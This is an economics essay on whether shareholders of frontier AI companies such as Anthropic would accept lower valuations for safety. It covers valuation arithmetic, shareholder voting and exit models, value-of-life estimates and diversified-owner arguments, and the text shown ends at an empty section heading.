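# Will shareholders of AI companies accept lower valuations for the sake of safety? Theory, evidence and the record of firms that gave up profit

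## What would it mean for shareholders to accept a lower valuation?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They are usually called frontier AI companies, and some of them describe their own technology as dangerous. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Most proposals for lowering such risks would be expensive for a company, such as testing a model for longer before release, keeping a dangerous model off the market, turning a customer away, or using computing power for safety research instead of products.

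Customers may bear a little of that expense through higher prices, and staff through lower pay, but most of it falls on the company's owners, because they get only what remains after the company has paid its employees, suppliers, lenders and taxes. How careful an AI company will be when care is expensive therefore depends partly on how much money its owners are willing to lose. When Anthropic was about to list its shares, Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of the company's promises comes if public benefit "becomes costly" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

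### Shares, valuations and the required return

A share is part ownership of a company, and it entitles the holder to part of the profits and, in most cases, a vote. The company's valuation is what all its shares are worth together. Since most of the profits lie in the future, the valuation is a judgement about how much the company will earn.

Investors count a distant dollar for less than a near one. They could have put the money to work elsewhere in the meantime, and the distant dollar may never come. The yearly return they demand for holding a share is the required return, and it is higher for riskier companies. If investors require a return of *r* and expect profits of *P₁* next year, *P₂* the year after and so on, the valuation is

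*V = P₁/(1 + r) + P₂/(1 + r)² + P₃/(1 + r)³ + …*

At a required return of 10 percent, a dollar due in one year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar due in ten years is worth 39 cents. If investors expect the same profit *P* every year forever, the company is worth *P/r*, where *r* is the required return. At 10 percent, a company that investors expect to earn $100 billion a year is worth $1 trillion.

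So a valuation can move because people change their minds about the profits or because they change the return they insist on. The first kind of change can be large and sudden. In October 2026 investors lowered the valuation they had in mind for Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, according to Reuters' sources cited in *Investerare prutar på Anthropic* (Colliander, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was still growing, but more slowly. It had risen by 45 percent in three months, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. By late November, when the shares were trading, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion company.

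The same formula shows that a lower valuation and a lower return are different losses, borne by different people. Suppose the company that earns $100 billion a year adopts a safety policy that permanently costs it $10 billion a year. If investors still demand a 10 percent return, the valuation drops at once from $1 trillion to $900 billion, and those who held the shares when the policy was announced lose $100 billion. People who buy after the drop give up nothing, because $90 billion on $900 billion is still 10 percent. If investors instead like the policy enough to accept 9 percent, $90 billion a year is worth $1 trillion, so the price doesn't change, and everyone who holds the shares from then on bears the cost through a lower annual return.

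A discount on a cautious company's shares can mean that new investors are declining to pay for its caution. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* includes the remark that this status "could cause some investors to discount the stock". Investors who did so would protect their own return, and the existing owners would bear the cost.

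### Buying, voting and putting up with it

An investor can accept less by buying shares at a price that gives a lower expected return than equally risky shares elsewhere. Investors can do this individually, without a meeting or a majority vote. It matters most when a company is selling new shares, because the company can then raise money more cheaply than its rivals.

A second way to accept a lower valuation is to vote for a policy that will lower profits, or for directors who intend to adopt one. All existing owners then lose money as the valuation falls, including those who voted against. Not every owner has a meaningful vote, however. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes one class of shares for business partners that carries almost no voting rights, and another that gives its founders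 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters.

Managers can also make the costly decision themselves, and shareholders can tolerate it by not suing, voting out the directors or selling their shares. Economists call selling or refusing to buy *exit*, and voting or pressing managers *voice*; tolerance involves neither. It requires the least of shareholders but is the hardest response to interpret, because a shareholder who stays quiet may approve of the decision, may not have noticed it, or may have had no way to stop it. If shareholders do not punish a company for holding back a product, that does not show they would have made the same choice.

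### When caution is a sacrifice

A profit sacrifice is a choice that lowers a firm's expected value to its owners, even after counting the effects on reputation, lawsuits and future regulation. Many precautions make owners richer, so this section considers only those that are profit sacrifices.

The test is whether an owner who cared only about money, and knew everything the managers knew, would have objected to the decision. If so, the decision was a sacrifice, and its size is the value that the owner would have saved by overruling it. Otherwise it was ordinary business. Because the definition uses expected value, a company that held back a model believing it would lose a lot of money by doing so made a sacrifice, even if the delay later turned out to be profitable. A company that lost money on a safety product it had hoped to sell did not make a sacrifice.

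Safety spending is most easily mistaken for sacrifice when it works as insurance. Suppose an accident would cost a company $200 billion, and spending $5 billion on extra testing cuts the chance of it from 5 percent to 1 percent. The expected saving is $8 billion, so an owner who cares only about money would approve the testing and be $3 billion ahead on average. AI companies have more reason than most to take such precautions, because they may be unable to buy insurance. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident.

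But self-interest justifies precautions only up to a point, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could cause an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, and a $20 billion precaution would make the accident one percentage point less likely. The precaution would reduce expected harm by $50 billion, of which the shareholders would have borne at most $10 billion. They would lose at least $10 billion by paying for it, although society as a whole would gain $30 billion. Shareholders' willingness to accept a lower valuation matters most for precautions like this one.

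The same calculation applies to marketing and legal risk, where only the part of the cost that a company never recovers is a sacrifice. Refusing to sell to an unpopular customer is good marketing if it attracts more business, or better engineers, than it drives away. Withdrawing a faulty product is prudent if the lawsuits would have cost more, and so is adopting a voluntary limit that prevents harsher regulation.

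The cost of a delay is easy to overestimate because the postponed revenue is much larger than the loss to shareholders. If a company launches a quarter late and its customers wait, it still collects the revenue and loses only the return on that money in the meantime. If a sum the size of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, $16.8 billion, arrived 90 days late, the company would miss its target by that amount, but its owners would lose only about $0.4 billion at a required return of 10 percent.

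Giving away the proceeds of an investment is different from accepting a lower valuation. Ortutay reported that Anthropic has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund and that its founders have committed to giving away 80 percent of their wealth. Such gifts change who receives the profits, but they do not make the company earn less or build its models more slowly.

In an article finished in 2009, the economists Bénabou and Tirole drew a related distinction between three kinds of corporate social responsibility. They argued that a firm may be taking a longer view of its own interest, doing good on behalf of stakeholders who have delegated the job to it, or funding philanthropy chosen by insiders. A firm that takes the longer view sacrifices nothing. Delegated good works can be a sacrifice that the owners have chosen. When insiders spend the company's money on their own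 causes, the owners make a sacrifice they didn't ask for and may or may not accept.

This test is hard to apply from outside the company. It compares the company's value with what its value would have been under a different decision, which nobody can observe. Even the actual value is hard to interpret, because a share price combines the profits investors expect with the return they require, and an outsider can't separate the two. Valuations also fluctuate for other reasons. One quarter of slower growth cut the valuation investors had in mind for Anthropic by about $500 billion, and a $20 billion sacrifice would be undetectable in a swing of that size.

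Managers' descriptions of their own choices are also unreliable. They have an incentive to present good business decisions as sacrifices when addressing the public, and to play down real sacrifices when addressing investors. After going through Anthropic's S-1 filing in detail, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company wanted to sound as normal as possible and was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If he is right, the filing understates what Anthropic would give up, but it would look much the same if the company lacked that willingness.

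### What a 90-day delay costs

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Rohan Sharma (2026), who works on international AI standards, suggested that directors estimate the cost of caution before they approve a launch by asking their finance chief to model a 90-day delay. The model would show which computing bills continue, what the company still owes its customers, and what happens to its cash. Sharma offered the 90 days as a stress test, not a standard, and the figure is well suited to a worked example.

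If a company is worth $1 trillion at a required return of 10 percent, and all its future profits arrive 90 days late with nothing else changed, its value falls to $977 billion. The delay divides each term in the valuation formula by a further 1.10 to the power 90/365, or 1.0238, so the owners lose 2.3 percent, or about $23 billion. More impatient owners lose more, and at a required return of 15 percent the same delay costs them 3.4 percent.

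The $23 billion loss assumes that everyone else waits too, but customers may not. As Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's customers can cut their usage relatively quickly. Some of those who try a rival's newer model during the delay will stay with it. If they take 5 percent of all later profits with them, the loss rises to $72 billion. If the company permanently loses more than about 2.4 percent of future profits to the rival, the lost customers cost it more than the delay itself.

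Anthropic would also have computing bills to pay during a delay. It has made about $750 billion of computing commitments, according to Mills, and some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mowshowitz put the total nearer $800 billion, while *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. As an illustration, if $750 billion fell due evenly over ten years and the company could neither use nor resell the capacity during a 90-day delay, the idle machines would cost it about $18 billion.

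| What happens during the 90 days | Value afterwards | Loss to owners |
|---|---|---|
| All profits arrive late, nothing else changes | $977 billion | $23 billion |
| Computing bills continue as well | $958 billion | $42 billion |
| A rival takes 5 percent of later profits, no idle computing | $928 billion | $72 billion |
| A rival takes 5 percent and computing bills continue | $909 billion | $91 billion |

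These figures are probably too high for the delay of a single model, because a company can keep selling its older models and put most of its idle machines to some use. But they could also be far too low. Mowshowitz read the filing as a plan to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If each lead helps a company gain the next, a 90-day delay might cost it a good deal more than 5 percent of its value.

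A company with enough cash can absorb a loss without a crisis. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, enough to cover 90 days of such bills several times over. A company with less cash could miss a payment, and Anthropic warned that failing to meet certain obligations might trigger defaults on others.

### Who the owners are

An AI company's shareholders include its founders, its employees and the venture investors who bought in while it was private. Suppliers can also own large stakes. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon was to own 14.7 percent of Anthropic after the share sale and Google 13.7 percent, and chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD agreed to buy shares too. Once the shares trade publicly, index funds also buy them, since these funds hold a little of nearly every large company. Some AI companies,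 such as OpenAI, also have a foundation among their owners.

The same delay would affect these shareholders differently. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*), worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The mildest version of the delay would cost each of them about $460 million, most of which they have promised to charity anyway. Amazon and Google would together lose about $7 billion on stakes worth over $300 billion. But they also rent chips to Anthropic and sell AI that competes with it (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*), so they would receive part of what Anthropic pays for the idle machines and perhaps gain some of the customers it loses.

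## Why would shareholders vote to give up money?

A shareholder who wants the world to be safer may not need the company's help. She could let it earn as much as it can and give her share of the profits to a cause she believes in. The economist Milton Friedman based the best-known argument against corporate good works on this possibility. Anyone who expects shareholders of an AI company to vote for safety measures that reduce its profits has to explain what is wrong with his argument.

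### Doing good with the dividends

Friedman (1970) argued in *A Friedman doctrine* that an executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on cutting pollution than the law or the firm's interest requires is spending other people's money. In effect he taxes the owners and decides how to use the proceeds, although no voter chose him and he has no special knowledge of social problems. Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor doing the same, because the money is his own.

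Friedman did object to shareholders forcing a company to behave more responsibly. Campaigners had recently called on General Motors shareholders to do this, and he saw it as some owners trying to make others contribute to causes against their will.

Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, call the underlying idea the "Friedman separation theorem" and illustrate it with the Sierra Club, an American conservation group. A firm whose shareholders care about the environment could cut its dividend and donate the money to the club. But if it pays the full dividend, shareholders can make the same donation themselves, and those who don't want to give can keep their money.

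The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept Friedman's argument for donations. But in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they object that a company often cannot separate the harm it does from the way it makes its money. They give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the sort used in mass killings. Shareholders could spend the profit on gun control, but that might achieve less than if Walmart stopped selling the magazines. Friedman's argument requires that owners can use the extra dividend to undo the harm. If undoing the harm costs more than preventing it, owners who care about the harm should want the company to prevent it.

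Much of the risk from AI passes this test. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion on testing and delay to make a dangerous model safer, but pays the money to its shareholders instead. The shareholders could fund outside research, help hospitals secure their computers or campaign for regulation. But they could not test an unreleased model without the company's permission, postpone its launch or get it back once thieves had copied it. Nor could any donation reverse human extinction, the worst outcome that Anthropic warned its investors about.

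Friedman's objection holds for some other spending that companies describe as safety, such as grants to outside researchers, which shareholders could make just as well themselves. It holds only partly for safety research inside the company, because only some of that research needs the newest models.

Friedman's complaint about spending other people's money also applies to only one of Bénabou and Tirole's three explanations of why companies do good. In the other two, a firm either does good to increase its long-term profits, which costs its owners nothing, or does good on behalf of its owners, customers or staff, who want the money spent that way.

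It can be easier for people to do good through a firm than on their own. Coffee drinkers could send money straight to plantation workers, but they would have to find out who the workers were and pay for thousands of small transfers. When people want a firm to avoid doing harm that the law allows, Bénabou and Tirole see no substitute for asking the firm itself.

The complaint applies when insiders choose the cause, such as giving the company's money to a concert hall the chief executive likes. Investors who want the highest return would not tolerate much of this, so the managers need protection from them. Outsiders find it hard to tell delegated philanthropy from insider philanthropy, but Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a company acting for its shareholders would advertise the policy to them, while insiders might keep it quiet. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down its willingness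 to pay for safety when it addressed investors, that is weak evidence that the willingness comes from insiders.

### How little altruism a vote needs

Suppose a proposal would cost a company *C* and prevent harm worth *H* to people outside it. An owner who holds a fraction *s* of the shares would lose *sC*. Everyone else would gain *H*, minus the *(1 − s)C* that the other owners lose. If she values a dollar in someone else's pocket at *w* of her own dollars, where *w* lies between 0 and 1, she should vote for the proposal when

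*w × (H − (1 − s)C) > sC*

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) derived this rule for polluting firms. It assumes that shareholders vote as if their own vote will decide the result, since otherwise their vote makes no difference. Rearranging the rule shows that an owner votes yes if *w* is at least *sC / (H − (1 − s)C)*. The table shows this minimum for a precaution that costs $10 billion and prevents $30 billion of harm.

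| Share of the company | Owner's loss | Net gain to everyone else | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percent | $100,000 | $20.0 billion | 0.000005 |
| 2 percent | $200 million | $20.2 billion | 0.01 |
| 50 percent | $5 billion | $25.0 billion | 0.2 |

A shareholder with a smaller stake loses less, but the good she can do by voting hardly changes. A holder of 0.001 percent gives up $100,000 and, if her vote is decisive, makes the rest of the world $20 billion better off. She will vote yes even if she cares about a stranger's dollar only 1/200,000 as much as her own. Her vote can do far more good than any charity could with the same $100,000, because it obliges all the other owners to pay too. Broccardo and colleagues compare it to a tax, which gets around the problem that everyone would rather someone else paid, but Friedman disliked this compulsion.

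Under this rule, shareholders vote against a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. If the same $10 billion prevented only $8 billion of harm, every owner would vote no, however altruistic, because the other owners would lose more than the public gained. This assumes that voters count the other owners' losses. Someone with a handful of shares who cares only about the harm would vote for almost any precaution, and Broccardo and colleagues note that critics often accuse activist shareholders of voting this way.

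They apply the rule to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic substance called PFOA into the Ohio River instead of burning it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented about $350 million of harm, according to estimates based on court documents. The Bronfman family owned about 20 percent of the company and would have lost $3.8 million if DuPont had burned the PFOA, so they would have needed a weight of about 0.01 to vote for it. At today's market size, an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the Bronfmans took part in the decision.

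These tiny weights rest on a debatable assumption about how shareholders care about harm. In their 2017 article, Hart and Zingales assumed that a shareholder feels responsible for the harm only in proportion to her stake. An owner of 0.001 percent then weighs a $100,000 loss against $300,000 of harm. The size of the stake cancels out, so every owner needs a weight above *C/H*, here one third. They chose this version so that small shareholders' concern for society would not far outweigh their concern for money, but the 2022 article dropped it as ad hoc.

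The two versions lead to very different predictions, since almost anyone with a conscience would pass the test at a weight of 0.000005, but many decent people would fail it at one third. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge experimental evidence that people's concern may not grow in proportion to the size of their impact, so the weights in the table are best read as the minimum altruism a vote could require.

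### Why selling works less well

An owner who dislikes what a company is doing can also sell. Broccardo and colleagues model an economy of many similar firms, each of which can pay to become clean. If some investors refuse to hold shares in dirty firms, the price of those shares drops and less scrupulous investors buy them. When a fifth of investors refuse, valuations fall by only about a fifth of what it would cost a firm to reform. If the same investors shun a single firm, its price doesn't move, because they swap shares with investors who don't mind.

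Selling also takes far more altruism than voting, because the seller bears the cost of her choice alone. In the model, clean and dirty firms end up with the same share price although the dirty ones earn more, so a shareholder who insists on clean shares accepts a lower return. She will do so only if her weight on others is at least three quarters of *C/H*. If every firm faced the $10 billion choice in the table, this threshold would be 0.25. Once enough firms have reformed, those who sold have a reason to buy back the dirty shares, and it is hard to stop them.

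The record of divestment fits the model. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study which found that the campaign to sell South African shares during apartheid didn't affect their prices. But the firms in their model don't need new money when investors turn against them. Frontier AI companies have needed a great deal, and a refusal to buy new shares could hurt them if nobody else stepped in. Selling also attracts publicity, which can change people's minds. And if most shareholders don't care about the harm at all, a vote achieves nothing, while selling may achieve a little.

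Votes can work as well as the model suggests only if shareholders get a binding vote on the precaution itself, and know and agree on what it costs and how much harm it prevents. American rules have often kept such questions off the ballot. In 1951 a federal court let the bus company Greyhound exclude a shareholder proposal to desegregate its buses. In 1954 the Securities and Exchange Commission allowed companies to exclude proposals about "ordinary business", and since the late 1970s lawyers have argued over which social questions are important enough to be exempt from that rule.

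At Anthropic, the founders have 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, so other shareholders cannot outvote them if the founders vote together. Under the voting rule, this might help, because an owner is reluctant to lose money and each founder owns only about 2 percent of the company. A founder with that stake needs a weight of 0.01 to vote for giving up money, compared with 0.2 for someone who owned half the company.

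### Amoral drift

A company may not act cautiously even if all its owners would vote for caution. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift and use the example of a takeover bid to explain it.

Suppose a company would be worth $1 trillion if it were run only for profit, but its policy of caution lowers this to $990 billion. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a valuation of $994 billion. He adds that if he gets more than half of them, he will make everyone who refused sell at a valuation of $992 billion. He will then scrap the policy.

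A shareholder with 0.001 percent of the company gets $9.94 million by accepting the bid. If she refuses, she gets $9.92 million if the bid succeeds and keeps shares worth $9.90 million if it fails. She does better by accepting in either case, and because her decision almost certainly won't affect the result, she doesn't feel responsible for it. Every other small shareholder reasons the same way. The bidder gets the company and makes $6 billion, even if most of the people who sold to him would have voted against him.

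There is no equally strong pressure on reckless companies to become cautious. A rich altruist who wanted to change such a company would have to pay at least $1 trillion for a company that would be worth $990 billion under the cautious policy. Because he would bear the whole $10 billion loss, he would need to put a weight above one third on other people's welfare, while a small shareholder could vote for the same policy with a weight of 0.000005.

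Such bids are now rare in the United States. Courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have made it hard to force out the remaining shareholders at a much lower price. Most boards can also use a poison pill, which makes a hostile purchase ruinously expensive, so in practice a bidder has to win a shareholder vote first. Hart and Zingales still expect some drift, because many directors and fund managers believe they have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

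*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against profit-seeking shareholders but left themselves exposed to suppliers and employees with a stake in future profits. If that is correct, a company could fail to act cautiously even when its shareholders want it to.

### Owners who disagree about the harm

The voting rule treats *H* as a known number, but for AI it is highly uncertain. Suppose an accident would do $5 trillion of damage and a $10 billion precaution would make it slightly less likely. An owner who thinks the precaution cuts the chance by 0.6 percentage points puts the benefit at $30 billion and votes yes. Another owner who thinks the cut is 0.1 points puts the benefit at $5 billion and votes no, even if he cares about strangers as much as about himself. Nobody can measure the chance of an unprecedented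 accident that precisely, so a vote on AI safety may depend more on what the owners believe than on how generous they are.

Broccardo and colleagues concede that companies usually know more about the harm than investors do, and that managers may not report it faithfully. They also cite research on ratings of firms' environmental and social records, which found that more than half of the disagreement between raters came from measuring the same thing differently.

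Some shareholders may prefer not to know how safe their company is. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment in which people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 each. About three quarters chose the equal split. When the experimenters hid the stranger's payoff but let people look it up at no cost, half took the $6 without looking. Shareholders could likewise leave a company's safety reports unread. Hart and Zingales reply that responsibility is harder to avoid when someone puts the question to a vote.

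They propose that boards poll shareholders on a few fundamental choices, and that a proposal should need the backing of perhaps 5 percent of the shares to go to a vote. But they admit that if owners' social views differ enough, maximising market value might be the best workable goal. This objection is serious for AI, because people who have studied the risks for years still disagree widely about them.

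### Fund managers who vote for savers

When Friedman wrote, households owned about 80 percent of publicly traded American shares. In their 2017 article, Hart and Zingales put the household share at 27 percent and the share held by institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, at 60 percent. Small shareholders, who would need little altruism to vote to give up money, therefore often have no vote because they invest through a fund. The fund manager who votes for them may consider only returns, or may follow his own politics instead of theirs.

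Savers can regain some say over how their shares are voted. By 2022, according to Broccardo and colleagues, the asset manager BlackRock had begun to let some investors decide how it voted their shares, and the British start-up Tumelo was collecting savers' preferences for brokers. Savers can also move their money to a fund that announces how it will vote. Unlike selling a company's shares, this shifts voting power, because the fund they join grows and the one they leave shrinks.

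Such a fund could also pay to put proposals on the ballot. If each one cost $1 million, a saver with a weight above 0.00005 would be willing to cover the cost of the AI proposal in the table, provided she expected it to pass. That threshold is ten times what the holder of 0.001 percent needs to vote, but it is still very small. Getting savers' attention is harder, since most of them chose their fund for other reasons.

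### Leaving it to governments

Friedman wanted the law to deal with pollution. He thought people who wanted companies to solve social problems because politics was too slow had failed to persuade their fellow citizens and were trying to get their way undemocratically. Hart and Zingales agree that if governments made companies pay for all the damage they did, shareholders would be right to want maximum profit.

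Governments often fail to stop companies from causing harm. Bénabou and Tirole blame lobbying, the limits of national jurisdiction and the cost of gathering information. All three apply to AI. A government cannot directly regulate a laboratory in another country, and it may know less about an unreleased model than the company that built it. But shareholders usually know even less. A regulator can force a company to hand over test results and can bind its rivals too, which a vote at one company can't do. So a good law would work better than a shareholder vote, and the case for votes is strongest where there is no such law.

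That leaves Friedman's objection that outvoted shareholders lose money on a policy they opposed and can't avoid the loss by selling, because the share price has already fallen. The objection is strongest when a company changes course after people have invested, and much weaker when the founders commit it to caution before selling any shares. In Hart and Zingales's model, investors who expect the cautious policy pay less for their shares, so the founder who wanted the policy bears the cost.

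## Do shareholders gain enough from safer AI to pay for it?

Under the voting rule of Broccardo and colleagues, shareholders give up money because they care a little about other people. But a selfish shareholder may want safer AI too. An accident could kill her or ruin other companies whose shares she owns.

### What a shareholder would pay to stay alive

Economists infer how much people value their safety from what they pay to avoid small risks. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. American government agencies use a value of about $10 million or more when they set safety policy, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

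At that value, one percentage point less risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person. Suppose an AI company could reduce everyone's risk by that much, but only through a policy that halved its valuation. A shareholder with $50,000 in the company would lose $25,000 and come out $75,000 ahead. A founder with $10 billion in the company would lose $5 billion, which is 50,000 times what she gained. Anyone with less than $200,000 in the company should want the policy.

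The same arithmetic applies to milder policies. The simplest 90-day delay considered earlier cost a $1 trillion company 2.3 percent of its value. If the delay lowered everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points, it would be worth $1,000 to each person, so anyone with less than about $43,000 in the company would gain. A saver with $500,000 in an index fund that kept 2 percent of its money in the company would lose $230 on the shares. But shareholders get votes per share, so one founder who loses can outvote thousands of savers who gain.

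### What a whole society should pay

Jones built a model to work out how much a society should spend on making AI safer. One average person stands for the whole population. She divides her income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. She is selfish and puts no value on future generations. Her best choice satisfies

*s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V*

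where *s* is the share of income that goes to safety and *δ* is the risk of extinction. *V* is the value of her remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more on safety. Jones sets *V* at about 180, because $10 million is roughly 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious 0.01 for *η*, society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income on safety.

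In the full model, *η* depends on how much people spend. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of the 1 percent risk, and that spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

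Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero when the risk is 0.1 percent. Using a different model, Growiec and Prettner (2025) found in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid even a 1 percent chance of doom.

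These results assume that everyone pays. When a company makes the sacrifice, its owners pay and everyone else benefits for free. A policy that lowered the risk of death by one percentage point for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion to them, while the owners of a $1 trillion company might lose $500 billion. Jones acknowledges that AI companies' decisions have "huge externalities", meaning effects on people who have no part in them, and suggests taxing AI chips to fund safety research as one possible remedy.

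An investor deciding whether to buy shares has even less reason to consider the danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models small investors who each treat the shared risk as given, because their own investment is too small to change it. Each keeps investing in AI until the cost of one more unit equals the present value of the dividends it will pay. So the survival argument can support a vote for caution, but it gives a selfish investor no reason to accept a lower return on the shares she buys.

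### How much would a billionaire pay?

The founder's loss looked so large because the example used the same $10 million value for her life as for everyone else's. But rich people pay more for safety, and how much more depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as they get richer.

Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* what risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In the model, AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but first carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. Risk aversion, written *γ*, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a *γ* of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. At 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling, so people who already have plenty gain little from more.

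| Risk aversion (*γ*) | Highest acceptable risk if AI only speeds up growth | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35 percent | 57 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 29 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 26.5 percent |

If *γ* is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to risk their lives for higher living standards.

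The same formulas give a rough idea of what a billionaire would pay. Suppose a founder's whole fortune is $10 billion and she spends 4 percent of it, or $400 million, a year. That is 10,000 times the average American consumption of $40,000 that Jones used. The table shows the most she would pay to remove a 1 percent chance of dying.

| How the value of her life depends on wealth | Most she would pay |
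|---|---|
| Fixed at $10 million | $100,000 |
| Rises as in Jones's model with a *γ* of 1 | $1.4 billion |
| Rises as in Jones's model with a *γ* of 2 | All but about $14 million of her fortune |

She would reject the policy that cost her $5 billion in the first two cases and accept it in the third. With a *γ* of 2, the last few billion dollars of her fortune are worth almost nothing to her, so she would give them up for a slightly better chance of surviving.

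I would not put much weight on any single row, because the formulas describe ordinary consumption and a shareholder may want the money for something else, such as power, status or philanthropy. Anthropic's founders have promised most of their wealth to charity, so a lower valuation might take little from their personal comfort, but it would leave them less to give away. Founders may also enjoy risk more than most people do. Jones (2025) raised a similar possibility on a lecture slide ("Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?") when presenting the result that a society with a *γ* of 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

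The last column of Jones's table also gives shareholders a selfish reason to oppose caution. If AI would soon cure enough diseases to halve a death rate of 1 percent a year, postponing it by 90 days would lower the average person's chance of survival by about 0.12 percentage points. The delay would make that person safer only if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than that. Old or sick shareholders would lose more by waiting.

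### Owners of the whole market

An AI accident could also do enormous damage without killing many people, for example by shutting down banks and power grids. Shareholders of the company responsible would lose at most the value of their shares in it. But a diversified shareholder, such as an index fund, also owns shares in the banks and power companies, and could lose money on those too.

Suppose a precaution costs the AI company *C* and saves all other listed companies an expected *D*. An investor who owns a fraction *a* of the AI company and a fraction *b* of the others gains if

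*b × D > a × C*

An index fund that owns the same fraction of every company gains whenever *D* is larger than *C*. This is true whatever the size of its stake, and it doesn't depend on altruism.

The 90-day delay costs the AI company $23 billion, so a fund that owns 5 percent of every company loses $1.15 billion. If the delay reduces the chance of an accident that would cost other companies $10 trillion by half a percentage point, it saves those companies $50 billion on average. The fund's share of that is $2.5 billion, for a net gain of $1.35 billion. A technology fund with 5 percent of the AI company but only 1 percent of the others would have a net loss of $650 million.

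Index funds also have less reason to fear competition. If the delay drove customers to a rival and cost the company $72 billion, $49 billion of that could be added to the rival's valuation. A fund that owned both companies would bear only its share of the remaining $23 billion. But the delay would make nobody safer if the rival took the same risk.

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, used the diversified-owner argument to explain why large investors press oil companies to pollute less. In Condon's example, BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40 percent, and their shares fall by 20 percent, which costs BlackRock $6.3 billion. But the cut would spare the rest of BlackRock's portfolio an estimated $9.7 billion of damage, based on a standard model of the climate and the economy. Condon acknowledges that this simplifies the trade-offs, and Gordon (2022),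 in *Systematic Stewardship*, points out that other oil producers might make up for the lost output.

Gordon makes a related argument about risk. An index fund gains little when Burger King takes customers from McDonald's, because it owns both, but it cannot escape a danger to the whole economy. Gordon argues that it should therefore use its votes to reduce such dangers, even if some of its companies earn less. The clearest example Gordon gives is a large bank. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the losses spread far beyond its shareholders, so an index fund should support a cautious bank against an activist investor who wants the bank to take more risk.

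A frontier AI company might cause an accident that damages the whole market, as a bank can, whereas no single oil company can cause a climate disaster. The diversified-owner argument is therefore stronger for AI than for the climate, where scholars have mostly discussed it.

The law professor Fisch (2020), commenting on Gordon's paper, questioned whether investors gain when market-wide risk falls, since they already earn a higher return for bearing it. Current owners do gain, because share prices rise. If the required return on the whole market dropped from 8 to 7.9 percent and profits stayed the same, share prices would go up by about 1.3 percent. People who bought later would get a slightly lower return on a safer investment.

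### Tallarita's objections

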